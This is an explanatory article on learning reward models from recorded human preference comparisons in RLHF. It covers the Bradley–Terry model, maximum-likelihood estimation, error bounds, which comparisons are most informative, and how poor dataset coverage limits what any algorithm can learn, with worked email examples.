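# Offline Preference Data with Poor Coverage and Unknown Reward Parameters

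## How is a reward learned from recorded human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its output. Usually, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A learning algorithm uses many such choices to estimate a reward, a number for every possible response that is higher the better people would like it. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. Often the choices come from a fixed collection that somebody else made earlier, so how well the trained model can perform depends on the contents of that collection.

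The method suits tasks whose goal is hard to specify, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Nobody has a formula for a tactful email, but most people can say which of two emails is more tactful. According to Lambert, a main reason the data work so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Developers could ask raters for scores instead, but scores tend to be noisy, which is why *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) prefers comparisons. One rater's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4, and a rater who gives two responses a 3 may still prefer one.

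### What a recorded dataset contains

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A is a short draft that apologises, mentions unexpected difficulties and promises a new date. Response B tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. A person picks A. This comparison is recorded as the prompt, the two responses, and a label for the preferred response. A dataset is a long list of such records.

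Labelers often record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. Some interfaces have a five-point or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most developers discard the strength before training and keep only the direction. According to Lambert, Meta used the strength in training its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. The label is also purely relative, so both responses may be wrong and the preferred one only less bad.

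The person who fits a reward to recorded comparisons has rarely chosen which responses were compared. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which OpenAI followed for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. Developers draw prompts from an existing collection, available models write several responses to each prompt, and a labeller ranks them. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs. The pairs therefore reflect how those models tend to respond. Sometimes developers choose the pairs more deliberately. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, they took every preferred response from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion, so the label depended only on which model wrote the response.

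Collecting new human comparisons is expensive, with Lambert putting a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Many teams avoid this cost by using labels from an AI judge. The statistics below also apply to those labels, but the underlying reward is the judge's rather than a person's.

### From labels to a reward

Labels are choices and a reward is a number, so something has to connect the two. Nearly all the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The model assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

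P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns a reward difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into about 73%, and a difference of 3 into about 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each time a person looks at a response, they perceive its true reward plus a random error, and that they pick whichever response seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

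This is a strong assumption. It implies, for instance, that if A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats a third response C in 73%, then A beats C in 88%. Real people's choices may not fit this pattern. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, notes that preferences drift while people label, depend on how the question is framed, and can even be circular when the material is complex. Lambert treats the formula as an approximation that often works well, and it seems right to treat the theorems built on it the same way.

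A second assumption concerns the reward itself. If every response had its own separate reward, a dataset could inform only about the responses it contains, and a language model can produce vastly more responses than any dataset holds. So the theory describes each response by a list of numbers, its features φ(x, y), and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them:

r(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y).

The reward parameters are the unknown weights θ*, and an estimate of them is written θ̂. When a person compares A with B, the probability of the label depends only on θ* · z, where z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) is the feature difference.

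If the only features are courtesy and humour, and response A has the values (1, 0) and B has (0, 0), then their difference is z = (1, 0). Labels for this pair give information about the weight of courtesy but not the weight of humour. They also give information about every other pair of responses, to any prompt, that differs only by one unit of courtesy.

The linear form closely matches the last layer of a typical neural reward model. To build such a model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal representation of a text into one number. That representation, often thousands of numbers long, corresponds to φ, and the weights of the added layer correspond to θ*. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe φ as a pre-trained model with its last layer removed. They acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's training could also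 change the earlier layers, and say they hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) also use fixed features for their results on RLHF in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. The theorems are therefore about fitting a last layer on top of a frozen network. Whether they also describe a network in which every layer changes during training is an empirical question.

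With both assumptions in place, the standard way to estimate θ* is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable. For n comparisons, with each zᵢ taken as the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, this means choosing θ to minimise

ℓ(θ) = −Σᵢ log σ(θ · zᵢ).

Developers use the same formula, with a neural network in place of θ · z, as the training loss of ordinary reward models.

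### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people compare the two emails and 73 of them prefer A. (Real datasets seldom repeat a pair so often, and rely on shared features to pool the information from different pairs.) Let Δ stand for the unknown reward difference between A and B. The logarithm of the probability of these labels is

73 log σ(Δ) + 27 log σ(−Δ).

The slope of the log-likelihood is 73 − 100σ(Δ), which is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.73. So the maximum likelihood estimate is Δ̂ = log(73/27), or about 0.99.

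Maximum likelihood gives only this one number, with no measure of its uncertainty, a limitation noted in Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. The uncertainty can be estimated from the curvature of the log-likelihood, which at the estimate is 100 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 19.7. The standard error is one over the square root of the curvature, about 0.23. The usual 95% range for the reward difference is about 0.55 to 1.44, which corresponds to a true preference for A of between 63% and 81%. Four times as many comparisons would halve the standard error. Zhu and colleagues state the large-sample version of this rule for many parameters at once.

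If all 100 people had chosen A, the method would have produced no finite estimate, because every increase in Δ would make the labels slightly more probable. Theorists avoid this by assuming a limit on the size of θ*.

The 0.99 is a difference between two rewards, and more comparisons would still give only differences. Rewards of 0.99 for A and 0 for B predict the same labels as rewards of 100.99 and 100, because the added constant cancels in the subtraction. Chen and colleagues point out that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect the choice among responses to one prompt, since their order stays the same, but it means that a score of 5 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 3 on another. When a unique answer is convenient, researchers choose one by convention. Zeng and colleagues fix the reward of one reference response, while Zhu and colleagues require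 the parameters to sum to zero.

The labels do, however, constrain the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward would raise the predicted share for A from 73% to 88%, which would not match the labels.

### What the estimate is for

A policy is a rule, such as a language model, that gives each prompt a response or a probability distribution over responses. Developers have two common ways to get a better policy from the comparisons.

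On the first route, the developers fit a separate reward model and then use it to train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the policy close to a reference model π_ref, normally the language model as it was before this stage, the developers subtract a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

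The second route is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

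The last term is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we take the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, just as the constant did above. This leaves the reward difference expressed in terms of the policy's probabilities. DPO puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and adjusts the policy to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

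In the email example, an unrestricted policy's log-odds of A over B would end up 0.99/β higher than the reference model's. With β = 1, its odds of writing A rather than B would be 2.7 times the reference model's. With β = 0.1, they would be about 21,000 times as large, so the policy can write A rather than B almost every time even though only a modest majority of 100 people preferred A.

Reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in the comparisons of the two methods that Lambert surveys, but DPO remains popular because it is much simpler. Both methods start from the same human preference labels and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, and neither can learn anything about a feature difference that is missing from the labeled pairs.

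The measure of success is suboptimality: the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the policy learned. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, with π* for the best policy and π̂ for the learned one, it is the average over prompts of

r(x, π*(x)) − r(x, π̂(x)),

where r is the true reward. If the true difference between the emails is 0.99 and no third response exists, a policy that always writes B has a suboptimality of 0.99 on that prompt, and one that tosses a coin has about half that. A policy that always writes A has none, even if it rests on a poor estimate. Putting the difference at 0.3, or at 3, leads to the same choice. Errors in the estimated reward cost something only when they change what the policy does. (Some authors, Chen and colleagues among them, include the penalty for leaving the reference model when they compare policies.)

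### Offline, online and hybrid learning

So far, the comparisons have come from a fixed dataset that nobody can add to, a setting Chen and colleagues call offline RLHF. In online RLHF, the learner requests new comparisons as it goes and can use earlier results to choose them. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) defines hybrid learning, for reinforcement learning in general, as having both an existing dataset and the ability to gather new data. The method in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* is a small-scale case that starts an online learner from recorded preferences of uncertain quality.

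The word "online" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) and much other work on language models, a method is online if it trains on fresh responses from the current policy, and offline if, like DPO, it trains on a fixed set of responses. By that definition, the first route above is online even when a reward model does all the scoring and no person labels anything new. From here on, "online" means that new comparisons arrive.

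Two difficulties make it hard to learn a good policy from a recorded dataset. The first is gaps in the data. A hundred labels on courtesy provide no information about the weight of humour, so if the best responses are funny, no fitting method can discover that from the record. New comparisons could fill the gap, but they cost money, so it matters which ones to buy. The second difficulty is that the most precise formulas for the remaining error, which would show where a new label is most valuable, depend on the true reward parameters, which are unknown. The standard error above, for example, depends on the true probability that people prefer A. The figure of 0.23 came from using the observed 73% instead, but no such estimate is available before anyone has compared the two emails.

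## How accurate is the learned reward, and what does the error depend on?

The standard error in the email example is for a single reward difference, estimated from 100 labels for one pair. A real dataset has many features, so the error is a vector, θ̂ − θ*, which may be small in some directions and large in others. Two kinds of bound limit this error. The first uses only quantities the analyst knows or assumes before reading any labels, but is loose. The second is much sharper but depends on the true reward parameters.

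Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the computable kind for the maximum likelihood estimate. With d features and n comparisons, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ].

Here δ is the accepted probability of failure, C is an unspecified constant, and B is the assumed maximum length of θ*. The constant γ depends on how large the reward differences could be, and it often affects the bound more than anything else in the formula. The last term, λB², comes from a correction for features that the data barely cover. Without that term, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as the standard error does.

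### What the norm measures

The double bars on the left denote a norm, which measures the length of a vector. If we ignore λ for now and write u for the error θ̂ − θ*, the squared norm is uᵀΣu. Since the data matrix Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the dataset, this equals the average of (u · zᵢ)², where u · zᵢ is the error in the estimated reward difference for comparison i. The norm is therefore the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences over the pairs that people compared.

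Suppose that in 90% of the comparisons the two emails differ by one unit of courtesy, and in the other 10% by one unit of humour. An error of 0.2 in the weight of courtesy adds 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 to the squared norm. An error of 0.6 in the weight of humour adds 0.1 × 0.6², which is also 0.036. The same bound therefore allows an error three times as large for humour. If nobody had compared emails that differ in humour, an error of any size in its weight would add nothing to the norm.

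To get from the norm to the error for one particular feature difference z, we can use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|z · u| ≤ √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) · ‖u‖_Σ.

The square root is about 1.05 for one unit of courtesy and about 3.2 for one unit of humour. If nobody compared a feature, Σ has no inverse and the inequality gives no limit on the error.

Adding λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, to Σ makes it invertible but adds the term λB² to the bound. In a direction without data, though, the corrected bound adds little to the assumption that θ* has length at most B. According to Zhu and colleagues, λ can be zero if Σ is invertible. Otherwise they suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the square root equal and increases the bound by only a constant factor.

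### Where the bound comes from

The proof uses the loss ℓ(θ) divided by n. Random labels give this loss a nonzero slope at the true parameters θ*, so its minimum lies away from θ*. The distance depends on the size of that slope and on how strongly the loss curves upward.

**Gradient at the truth.** Fix the order of the two responses in each pair before the label arrives. Let yᵢ be 1 if the person prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ = σ(θ* · zᵢ) be the true probability of a 1. The gradient of the loss at θ* is

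g = −(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ.

Each yᵢ − pᵢ is zero on average, so g would vanish with unlimited data. With n labels, the expected squared size of g, measured as gᵀΣ⁻¹g, is at most d/(4n). The 4 appears because a yes-or-no label has a variance of at most 1/4, and the d appears because zᵢᵀΣ⁻¹zᵢ averages d over the dataset. A concentration inequality, which limits how far a sum of random terms strays from its average, gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ and adds the log(1/δ) term.

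**Curvature.** The matrix of second derivatives of the loss at any θ is

(1/n) Σᵢ σ′(θ · zᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ, where σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)).

The derivative σ′ is 1/4 at t = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. If M is the largest reward difference that the assumptions allow, σ′ is never smaller than

γ = σ′(M) = 1 / (2 + e^M + e^(−M)).

So the curvature in every direction is at least γ times what the data matrix alone would give, and the loss at θ̂ is at least (γ/2)‖u‖²_Σ above its tangent at θ*.

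**Combination.** The estimate θ̂ minimises the loss, so the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*. The tangent must therefore fall, between θ* and θ̂, by at least as much as the curvature lifts the loss above it. By Cauchy–Schwarz the tangent cannot fall by more than √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g) · ‖u‖_Σ, so

(γ/2) ‖u‖²_Σ ≤ √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g) · ‖u‖_Σ.

Dividing by ‖u‖_Σ and inserting the size of the gradient gives the lemma, with 1/γ in front of √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

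The lemma generalises a theorem that Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* for d items that each have a separate score. They also proved that, once n is large enough, no estimator can guarantee a squared error of smaller order than d/n. The bound therefore has the right dependence on d and n. Their results do not show that its dependence on the reward range is right, because the gap between the constants in their upper and lower bounds widens as the range grows.

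Zhu and colleagues extend the lemma to rankings that developers split into pairs. The bound keeps the same form, but n is now the number of rankings rather than the number of pairs. The data matrix includes all the pairs from each ranking.

The paper also gives a version of the theorem for rewards that are not linear in their parameters, which is closer to a network whose earlier layers change during training. This version's error bound has an additional term that depends on how strongly the reward function curves. The term does not shrink as the number of comparisons, n, grows, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that more comparisons will bring the error to zero for such networks. Removing the term was an open problem when the paper was written.

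### How the reward range enters

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/γ², which grows roughly as e^(2M). The last column of the table below shows how many comparisons would lower the bound to 0.5 with 10 features and 95% confidence, if the unspecified constant C were 1.

| Largest reward difference M | Preference for the better response at M | 1/γ² | Comparisons needed |
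|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 26 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 22,600 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 485 million | 25 billion |

The correct value of M is 2LB. If every feature vector has length at most L and θ* has length at most B, every reward lies between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB. Zhu and colleagues give LB in the statement of the lemma, but use 2LB in its proof and in their theorem on split rankings. With LB = 5, using LB instead of 2LB would reduce 1/γ² from 485 million to 22,600.

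Some dependence on the range is unavoidable. Shah and colleagues show that the worst-case error grows without limit if the rewards can be arbitrarily far apart, because it is very hard to tell a large difference from a huge one when the labels nearly always agree. The email example was an extreme case, where 100 identical labels gave no finite estimate.

In some human data, M looks fairly moderate. In *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020) fitted logistic models to people's comparisons of shoes and found a smallest curvature of around 0.1, which corresponds to a preference of about 89%. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. Among pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, the largest log-odds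 were near 1.8, a preference of about 86%.

But the Arena figure is an average over many prompts and voters, and M has to cover the most lopsided pair of responses that the reward could produce. A model that wins 86% of votes overall may win almost every vote on an easy factual question. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), it is common with language models for nearly everyone to prefer one response to another, and bounds that are exponential in the reward range soon become vacuous. An M of 5 or more therefore seems a safer assumption for language models than an M of 2, and at 5 the lemma is already of little practical use as a number. (The same paper has a method for choosing comparisons that avoids the exponential factor.)

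### A sharper bound that contains the true reward

Much of the factor 1/γ comes from the proof, which uses the largest possible label variance in the gradient step and the smallest curvature in the curvature step. But the variance of a label and the curvature it contributes are the same quantity, p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of the preference. Both are high for a near-tie and low for a lopsided pair, so no pair has the combination of noisy labels and low curvature that the proof assumes.

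Even if every compared pair had a true reward difference of exactly M, the standard error would contain a factor of only 1/√γ. For M = 5, this factor is about 12, while the corresponding factor in the lemma is about 150.

Jun and colleagues avoid this by keeping the true variance of each label all the way through. Their bound uses the information matrix,

H = (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(θ* · zᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

which is the data matrix with each comparison weighted by the logistic derivative at its true reward difference. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, state the result with improved constants. For any one feature difference z, chosen in advance and of length at most 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

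|z · (θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ 2.4 · √(zᵀH⁻¹z / n) · √log(2(2 + m)/δ),

where m is the number of distinct feature differences in the dataset.

At θ*, the loss has curvature H and its gradient g has covariance H/n. When θ̂ is near θ*, its error is therefore approximately −H⁻¹g, with covariance H⁻¹(H/n)H⁻¹ = H⁻¹/n. So the standard error of the estimated reward difference is √(zᵀH⁻¹z / n), which was 0.23 in the email example. The rest of the proof accounts for how the curvature varies between θ* and θ̂. It uses a property of the logistic function called self-concordance, which here means that the curvature can change only gradually.

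The local bound can be much tighter than the lemma's. If every true reward difference in a dataset is below 1 but the analyst cautiously assumes M = 10, the lemma multiplies the error by 1/γ, or about 22,000. The corresponding factor in the local bound is at most 1/√0.197, or about 2.3. The local bound also has no explicit √d, because it limits the error for one z at a time. Bounding the error in every direction at once brings back a factor of about √d.

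The local bound does have conditions. The labels must not have influenced which pairs people compared, a condition that a learner choosing each comparison on the basis of earlier labels would break. There must also be enough data for θ̂ to be close to θ* already. Specifically, every compared pair must satisfy

zᵢᵀH⁻¹zᵢ / n ≤ 1 / [64 (d log 6 + log((2 + m)/δ))].

Jun and colleagues call this the burn-in condition. If the email comparison were the whole problem, with one feature, one distinct pair, δ = 0.05 and a true preference of 73%, meeting the condition would take about 1,900 labels, far more than the 100 in the example. With 1,900 labels, the bound allows an error of 0.27 either way, while the usual 95% range extends 0.10 either way. The bound is wider because it is guaranteed to hold for a finite sample, while the usual range is only an approximation.

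H depends on the unknown θ*, so this bound cannot be evaluated exactly. Once the labels are collected, however, θ̂ can replace θ* in the information matrix. Jun and colleagues prove that under the burn-in condition, this changes the squared standard error by a factor of at most 2.2. The resulting interval can be computed from the data, with a constant of 5.2 instead of the 3.5 in their original bound.

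However, the burn-in condition itself depends on θ*, which is unknown. To be sure in advance that the condition holds, the analyst must assume a reward range and replace H with its lowest possible value, γΣ. In the one-feature example, this raises the required number of labels from 1,900 to about 57,000 for M = 5 and 8.3 million for M = 10. The exponential factor therefore returns, but as e^M rather than e^(2M), and it affects the minimum amount of data rather than the width of the interval.

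### Which comparisons carry the most information?

The weights in H show how much information each label gives about a reward difference. This information is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest for a tie. If the true difference rises by 0.1 from a tie, the preference probability moves from 50% to 52.5%. The same rise from a difference of 5 moves it from 99.33% to 99.39%, which is much harder to detect.

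Labels on a lopsided pair are also less noisy, but this only partly makes up for the smaller slope. Statisticians measure the information in a label as the squared slope of the probability divided by the variance of the label. The slope and the variance are both p(1 − p), so the information is too. It is 0.25 for a tie, 0.197 for a difference of 1, 0.045 for a difference of 3 and 0.0066 for a difference of 5. One label on a tie therefore carries as much information as between five and six labels at a difference of 3, or about 38 labels at a difference of 5.

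Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the same matrix to the last layer of a neural reward model. They compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result provides little information about either player's ability. They also point out that an informative comparison needs a large feature difference as well as an uncertain label, because each term of H contains zᵢzᵢᵀ. People would split evenly between two nearly identical emails, but their choices would provide almost no information about the weight of courtesy.

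These two requirements often conflict. Suppose that courtesy is the only feature and its true weight is 1. If two emails differ by k units of courtesy, comparing them gives k²σ′(k) of information about the weight. This is 0.20 for k = 1, peaks at about 0.44 for k = 2.4 and falls to 0.17 for k = 5. The best comparison is therefore one on which about 92% of people agree, well away from a tie. If the true weight were 2, the best k would be 1.2. With several features the conflict can disappear, because a much more courteous email and a much funnier one may be almost equally good, so that the features differ greatly but the label is still uncertain. But recognising such a pair requires knowing roughly how people trade courtesy against humour, which is what the comparisons are being used to learn.

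All of this relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Xing points out that labels may also split evenly when one response is much better in a way that people fail to notice, such as when the other contains a subtle factual error. Xing multiplies the reward difference by an attention factor β inside the logistic function, which multiplies the information per label by β². At β = 0, the labels are random and split evenly, as they would for a perfect tie, but they contain no information about the reward.

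Xing examined how much sensitivity can vary, using data from an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The estimated β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a sixfold range that implies a 36-fold range in information per label at a tie. Judging angles is not much like judging emails, so these figures may not carry over to preference data. Still, it seems unwise to treat every even split as a valuable comparison.

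### Which quantities can anyone know, and when?

How accurate the estimate must be depends on its purpose and on quantities that are also unknown. To predict which response in a pair people prefer, the estimated reward difference only needs the right sign. By the usual standard error, about 20 labels are enough for the 95% range to exclude zero when the true difference is 1, but about 1,500 are needed when it is 0.1. Zhao and Jun's bound on the number of labels therefore divides the squared standard error for each pair by the square of its true reward gap. Bounds on suboptimality also depend on the unknown best policy, because the features of its responses determine which errors matter.

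| Quantity | Role in the bounds | When is it known? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size n | Error falls as 1/√n | Before collection, from the budget; for a recorded dataset, from the start |
| Data matrix Σ | Shows which directions people compared, and how often | Before collection if somebody fixes the pairs in advance; otherwise during it, as pairs are chosen. Needs no labels |
| Assumed reward range M, and so γ | Multiplies the error by 1/γ in the computable bound | Before collection, but only as an assumption |
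| True curvature σ′(θ* · z), and so H | Weights each comparison in the local bound | Never exactly. Estimates from θ̂ become available during collection and are reliable only with enough data |
| True reward gaps | Set how accurate the estimate must be to order the responses correctly | Never exactly. Estimates improve during collection, but only for feature differences that the comparisons cover |
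| Best policy | Determines which errors affect suboptimality | Never for certain. The estimated reward suggests candidates during collection |

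## What is missing when the comparisons cover the responses poorly?

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 comparisons between emails that people like almost equally. The two emails differ by one unit of courtesy in 9,900 comparisons and by one unit of humour in the other 100. Each label on a near-tie carries about 0.25 units of information. The weight of courtesy therefore has a standard error of 1/√(9,900 × 0.25), or about 0.02, and the weight of humour has one of 1/√(100 × 0.25), or 0.2. Reducing the error for humour to 0.02 would take a million comparisons in total if the proportions stayed the same, but only 9,900 extra comparisons if they all concerned humour.

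If no pair of responses differs in humour, the standard error of the humour weight is infinite, and no number of further comparisons of the same kind would make it finite.

A small number of labels can also be misleading. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) point out in *Sail into the Headwind* that a poor response compared only once may have won by chance. With a true reward gap of 1, this happens 27% of the time, and a training method that treats the label as correct then makes the poor response more likely. A good response that the original model already favoured can also lose its only comparison by chance, and training then makes the model worse than it was.

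### A coefficient for each policy

How much a gap in the data matters depends on the policy. To judge whether a policy improves on plain emails by being more courteous, nobody needs the weight of humour. Let w be the average feature vector of the policy's responses, minus some fixed reference vector v:

w = E[φ(x, π(x))] − v.

The error in the policy's estimated average reward, relative to the reference, is w · (θ̂ − θ*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

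√(wᵀΣ⁻¹w) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ.

The square root is the concentrability coefficient for linear rewards. Zhu and colleagues again add λI to Σ. For a learning method that penalizes poorly covered responses, they show that suboptimality is at most the error bound for θ̂ times the best policy's coefficient.

In the dataset above, Σ has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal. The coefficient is 1/√0.99, or about 1, for a policy that is one unit more courteous than the reference, and 1/√0.01, or 10, for a policy that is one unit funnier. Multiplying these coefficients by 2/√n, which is 0.02 here, gives the two standard errors again.

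The coefficient can miss poor estimates for individual prompts because w is an average over prompts. If a policy adds a joke to half of its emails and removes one from the other half, the humour component of w is zero. The policy's overall reward may then be well estimated even though the estimate for each email is poor. The coefficient also ignores the size of the reward difference within each compared pair. If the difference in the 100 humour comparisons were 5 instead of nearly 0, the coefficient would still be 10, but the standard error would be about 1.2 instead of 0.2.

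### Why subtract a reference vector?

Comparisons give information only about differences, so a coefficient built from the features of one response can be badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1), up to its sign, so the data matrix is

Σ = [0 0; 0 1].

Without a reference vector, the response with features (1, 1) has the coefficient √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which is about 100 for λ = 0.0001 and grows without limit as λ shrinks toward 0. The dataset therefore seems useless, even though people have compared the only two responses that exist.

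The trouble comes from the feature that both responses share. Its weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cannot affect the choice between them. Taking v = (1, 0) removes the shared feature. The response (1, 1) then has w = (0, 1) and a coefficient of 1/√(1 + λ), which is at most 1, and the response (1, 0) has a coefficient of 0.

Subtracting the same vector v everywhere doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the analyst can choose any v. Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data. With many prompts, another natural choice is the average feature vector of a reference policy's responses, which cancels features that belong to the prompt alone, such as its topic.

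### What can indirect comparisons supply?

The reward difference between two responses can be estimated even if people never compared them directly. If people compared A with B and B with C, adding the two estimated differences gives an estimate for A against C. Zhu and colleagues describe the case in which every response has its own reward. In that case, the data determine every reward difference if a chain of comparisons connects every pair of responses.

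But a connected dataset can still give imprecise estimates. With 10,000 direct comparisons near a tie, the standard error of the estimated reward difference between A and C is 0.02. If the same 10,000 comparisons are split evenly over a chain of k links from A to C, the standard error rises to 0.02k, because each link gets fewer labels and the errors of all the links add up. With ten links it is 0.2, the same as with 100 direct comparisons.

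A model can also use features to learn to prefer a response that the dataset lacks. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If people compare only (1, 0) with (½, ½), the labels also determine how (½, ½) compares with (0, 1), since the feature difference is the same. This inference depends on the assumption that reward is linear in those features.

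### When no algorithm can succeed

In each of these cases, the missing feature difference is a weighted sum of the feature differences between responses that people did compare, which means it lies in their span. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, require this of the feature difference between any two responses to the same prompt. They prove that if a problem fails this condition, there is a second problem, identical except for θ*, on which the same data are equally likely. For every algorithm, the sum of the expected suboptimalities on the two problems stays above a positive constant as n grows.

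Suppose that people compare only the courteous email below with the plain one.

| Email | Features (courtesy, humour) | Reward if θ* = (1, 0) | Reward if θ* = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Courteous | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Funny | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

Under either set of parameters, people prefer the courteous email 73% of the time. The labels therefore have the same distribution, so any algorithm chooses the courteous email with the same probability q in both cases. Its suboptimality is 1 − q if θ* = (1, 0) and at least q if θ* = (1, 2). These add up to at least 1, so the suboptimality is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, regardless of the number of labels.

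The general construction adds to θ* a vector perpendicular to all the compared feature differences. This changes the missing reward difference but none of the compared ones. Chen and Tan show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two label distributions is at most a constant times n times the mean squared change in the compared reward differences. That change is zero here, so the divergence is zero for every n.

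The argument requires that the missing difference could change which response is best. If the analyst knew that no email could have a reward above 1, they could rule out θ* = (1, 2). An analyst who believed that humour matters little would also have reason to favour one answer, but that belief would have to come from outside the dataset.

Thin coverage is a milder form of the same problem. Suppose that an alternative set of parameters changes the reward difference for z by η. By another of Chen and Tan's lemmas, the alternative that is hardest to detect changes the compared reward differences by a mean square of only

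η² / (zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

For η = 1 and the dataset of 10,000 comparisons, this is 0.99 for courtesy and 0.01 for humour. The labels therefore provide about 1/99 as much evidence against a false belief about humour as against one about courtesy. The denominator is the square of the concentrability coefficient, so a large coefficient reflects a real shortage of evidence and not just a loose proof.

### Does the dataset have to cover every policy?

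Chen and Tan's condition concerns every response that a policy might choose, but much of offline learning theory requires less. Single-policy coverage requires a limited coefficient for one policy, usually the best one, while all-policy coverage requires the same limit for every policy. Chen and colleagues note that the all-policy condition is much more demanding, because the dataset must cover bad choices as thoroughly as good ones.

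The emails in the table illustrate the difference. With the plain email as the reference, the policy that always writes the courteous email has a coefficient of 1, and the policy that always writes the funny email has an infinite coefficient, so all-policy coverage fails. Single-policy coverage holds if θ* = (1, 0), because the courteous email is then the best, but fails if θ* = (1, 2).

This is compatible with the impossibility result. An algorithm that always writes the courteous email is optimal under (1, 0) but has a suboptimality of 1 under (1, 2). Some methods have guarantees that require only single-policy coverage, but those guarantees give no useful bound under (1, 2).

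### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

For language models, researchers often measure coverage without features. If the responses in the dataset come from a distribution μ, the density ratio of a response y to a prompt x is π(y | x)/μ(y | x), its probability under the policy π divided by its probability under μ. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all prompts and responses. A value near 1 means the dataset looks almost as if the policy had written the responses.

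Song and colleagues take μ to be the reference model and define two conditions. The first, global coverage, sets one limit C for all policies. For each possible response, there is a policy that always writes it, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible responses of 53 tokens, so C must be at least that large. Global coverage is therefore unrealistic for ordinary text, which is a problem for methods that rely on it, such as DPO. Zeng and colleagues advise against using DPO when the dataset covers the possible answers poorly.

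Local coverage concerns only policies within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of the reference model. This limits the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, but the limit can be enormous because a small average divergence still allows a large ratio on a rare response. Song and colleagues calculate that the ratio can reach e^(ε/π(y | x)). For ε = 1 and a response with 1% probability under the policy, this is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

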